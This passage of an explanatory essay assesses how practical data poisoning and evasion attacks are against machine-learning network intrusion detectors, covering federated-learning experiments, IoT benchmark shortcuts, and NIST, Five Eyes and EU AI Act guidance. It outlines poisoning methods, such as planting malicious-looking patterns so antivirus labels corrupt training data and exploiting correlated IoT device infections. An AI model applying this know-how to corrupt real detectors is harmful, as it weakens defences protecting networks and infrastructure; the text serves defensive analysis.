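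Frequent retraining can also make evasion harder while giving poisoners more opportunities to corrupt the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when models keep changing. Traffic disguised to get past last month's model may not get past this month's.

Some evidence also suggests that attacks on deployed systems are feasible. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers evaded, but did not poison, a model in Gmail's malware-scanning system. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed how an attacker could poison malware classifiers without access to their labels. The attacker adds tiny malicious-looking patterns to harmless programs, antivirus engines label those programs malicious, and the classifiers train on the false labels.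 A network detector that took its labels from automatic alerts could have a similar weakness.

Apruzzese and colleagues are careful about their own claim. On whether real attackers compute gradients, their slides conclude: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### How many homes would an attacker need?

Experiments on federated learning often assume that the attacker controls a quarter of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker would need 250 million phones to control that share of Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations.

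They tested much smaller shares on two image datasets and one of shopping records. When 0.1% of participants trained on false labels, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwritten characters and from 86.6% to 85.1% on small photographs. Tampering directly with model updates did more damage. When only 0.01% of participants did this, accuracy on the characters fell to 73.4%. With simple defences, however, attacks by even 1% of participants usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute also worked well against false labels.

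Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data was completely ineffective against groups of up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, even when updates were combined by plain averaging. They consider tampered updates unlikely in such groups because the organisations have contracts with each other and professionals maintain their software.

Their results cover only attacks that try to lower overall accuracy, not those that hide one kind of malware. Clipping large updates, a defence they recommend, failed against the Mirai traffic in DÏoT. Limiting each home's data would also have helped little there, because the infected devices added only a modest amount of traffic.

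The number of homes sharing a model probably matters most. The main Mirai attack on DÏoT used 20 compromised homes in 100. If a million homes shared the model, the same proportion would be 200,000. The attack was not completely successful when 5% or fewer of the gateways were affected, which supports the sceptics' view of very large services.

Infections in IoT networks aren't independent. All weather stations of one model have the same software flaws, so someone who can infect one can often infect many. A detection model trained only on that device type, as in DÏoT, would then receive poisoned data from a large share of the homes that train it, even if the attacker controlled a tiny share of all homes. In a hospital, a hacked monitor can feed bad data to well-maintained training software without breaking any contract.

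### Benchmarks with shortcuts

The datasets are another reason for doubt. In ToN-IoT, Ortiz-Garces and colleagues found that the attacks on all seven devices fell within the same narrow range of dates. A model could predict attacks from the date without learning how the devices behaved, so the researchers removed the date and time-of-day features. The attacks also came mostly near the end of each recording, so when the researchers split the recordings by time, attacks made up 60% of the test events, compared with 13% to 22% of the events recorded for each device.

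Edge-IIoTset has a different shortcut. About 20% of its benign packets use the messaging protocol MQTT, but Ahsan and Liu note that none of its 14 attack types do. Their detector was almost perfectly confident that ordinary MQTT packets were benign. It had in effect learned to treat MQTT as a sign of harmless traffic, much as a backdoored detector learns a trigger, although nobody had poisoned the data. It might therefore miss an attack sent over MQTT.

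Such shortcuts can make a detector look more or less resistant to poisoning than it would be on a real network. If the date identifies nearly every attack, scattered false labels may do little harm. But if an attacker relabels the one feature range that the model relies on, the model could miss far more attacks than a detector with several good clues would. Many of the percentages in published experiments therefore depend as much on the recordings as on the models.

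Poisoning may still be harmful despite this criticism. The mathematics of shifted boundaries applies to any learned detector, and the Abilene and DÏoT experiments used traffic from working networks or real devices. But because the benchmarks are flawed, it is uncertain how much poison an attacker would need in practice.

### Guidance and law

The taxonomy NIST published in March 2025 is voluntary guidance. It gives developers and security staff a common vocabulary for attacks, along with ways to reduce the risks.

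*AI Data Security*, joint guidance that government agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand released in May 2025, treats maliciously modified data as one of three main risks, alongside the data supply chain and drift. It advises organisations to record where their data came from and to use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures, which reveal later changes such as edits to stored labels. These measures wouldn't stop a hijacked camera from supplying bad traffic, because a hash only shows that the data hasn't changed since someone recorded it.

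In December 2025, a larger group of agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers that control physical equipment. It calls for human oversight and for fail-safes that limit the harm if the AI goes wrong. These measures are well suited to defending against poisoning because they don't require operators to detect it.

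The European Union's AI Act makes some protection compulsory. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after its release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed into its later operation. A detector that selects its own training data has a similar problem.

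These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

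Even then, many intrusion detectors will probably fall outside Article 15. The Act counts AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. But according to recital 55, which helps courts interpret the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A detector that only monitors a water company's network for hackers would therefore probably be exempt. One that also monitored water pressure to prevent accidents might not be, even if it used the same model and an attacker could poison it in the same way.
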